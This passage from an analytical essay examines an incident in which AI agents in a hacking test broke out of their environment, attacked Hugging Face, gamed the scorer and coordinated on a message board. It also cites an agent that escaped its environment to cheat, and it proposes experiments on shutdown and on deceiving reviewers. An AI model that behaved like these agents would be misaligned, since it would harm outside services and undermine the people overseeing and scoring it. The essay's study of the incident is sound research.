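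But habit can't explain everything the agents did. In training, they had never attacked Hugging Face or had time for projects this long. They formed theories about the scorer, tested them and changed their plans when the results were disappointing. Cotra compares them to people, who inherit a liking for status and can use their general ability to plan to pursue it, for example by running for the senate. A mixture of habit and planning seems to fit the evidence better than either explanation alone.

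The agents cared a great deal about a test, even though a test, unlike training, doesn't reward them. Cotra argues that developers would discard a model that made an effort only during training, because it would be useless to customers. She also doubts that the test's subject, hacking, put the agents in a criminal frame of mind. OpenAI reported a similar case in biology, in which an agent that lacked a tool it needed broke out of its environment and cheated. That suggests the agents' behavior had more to do with the exercises being impossible than with their subject.

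The newsletter Contraptions describes a dispute between people who see the attack as the beginning of a machine civilisation and sceptics who see an ordinary security failure, involving badly isolated software and an irresponsible test. Poor security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why more than 90 percent of those on the message board took the opportunity. Someone can therefore accept the sceptics' account of the failure and still worry about the agents' motives.

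### Arepo's objection

Arepo, who thinks instrumental convergence is too murky to predict much, also objects to using it to explain the attack. The agents' sacrifices give this objection some merit. If the agents had protected their runs at all costs, people would have called it self-preservation, which is on every list of convergent goals. They gave up their runs instead, and one could say they were serving a shared goal. The theory didn't predict either result, because it can be made to fit both afterwards.

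A more careful version of the thesis predicts that agents with a good chance of passing will protect their runs more than agents that expect to fail. The record fits this reasonably well, since most volunteers had little budget left or thought they were poisoned. But the recruiters chose such agents deliberately, and nobody seems to have made the prediction in advance. The account based on learned cheating has the same weakness, because one can call almost any behaviour a habit once it has happened.

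### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Investigators can't simply repeat the episode, because OpenAI has withdrawn the main model and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers couldn't use it. All the agents came from one company, and most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board. If "tens of thousands" is right, OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 6 percent of them. The others may have had exercises they could solve, never found the board, or found it and left it alone.

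Researchers could still run other models in a properly closed copy of the same environment and change one condition at a time. The two main explanations lead to different expectations:

| Change | If agents reason about useful means | If agents repeat learned habits |
|---|---|---|
| Make every exercise solvable | They have less reason to gather extra access | They still look for message boards and ways out |
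| Tell agents that the scorer checks only the answer | They submit the answer and stop | They keep exploring |
| Use models that never trained in groups | They still pool their work when it helps | They cooperate much less |
| Give the agents conflicting goals | They cooperate only where their goals overlap | They help one another anyway |
| Say that people will check the records | They try to find out about those people and mislead them | They do much the same as before |

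The results might well be mixed, as Cotra's comparison with human motives suggests. Using models from several companies in the same run would also show whether the cooperation depended on the agents being copies of one another.

Other changes would test the two pictures of catastrophe more directly. To test for an indifferent optimiser, researchers could replace the pass mark with a score that has no upper limit and see whether the agents ever stopped acquiring resources. To test for rivals, they could let agents find out, while they still expected to pass, that someone was about to switch them off. Every agent should also have an obvious way to contact a human, because the July transcripts don't show whether the agents kept quiet out of loyalty to one another or because reporting the attack wasn't part of the exercise.
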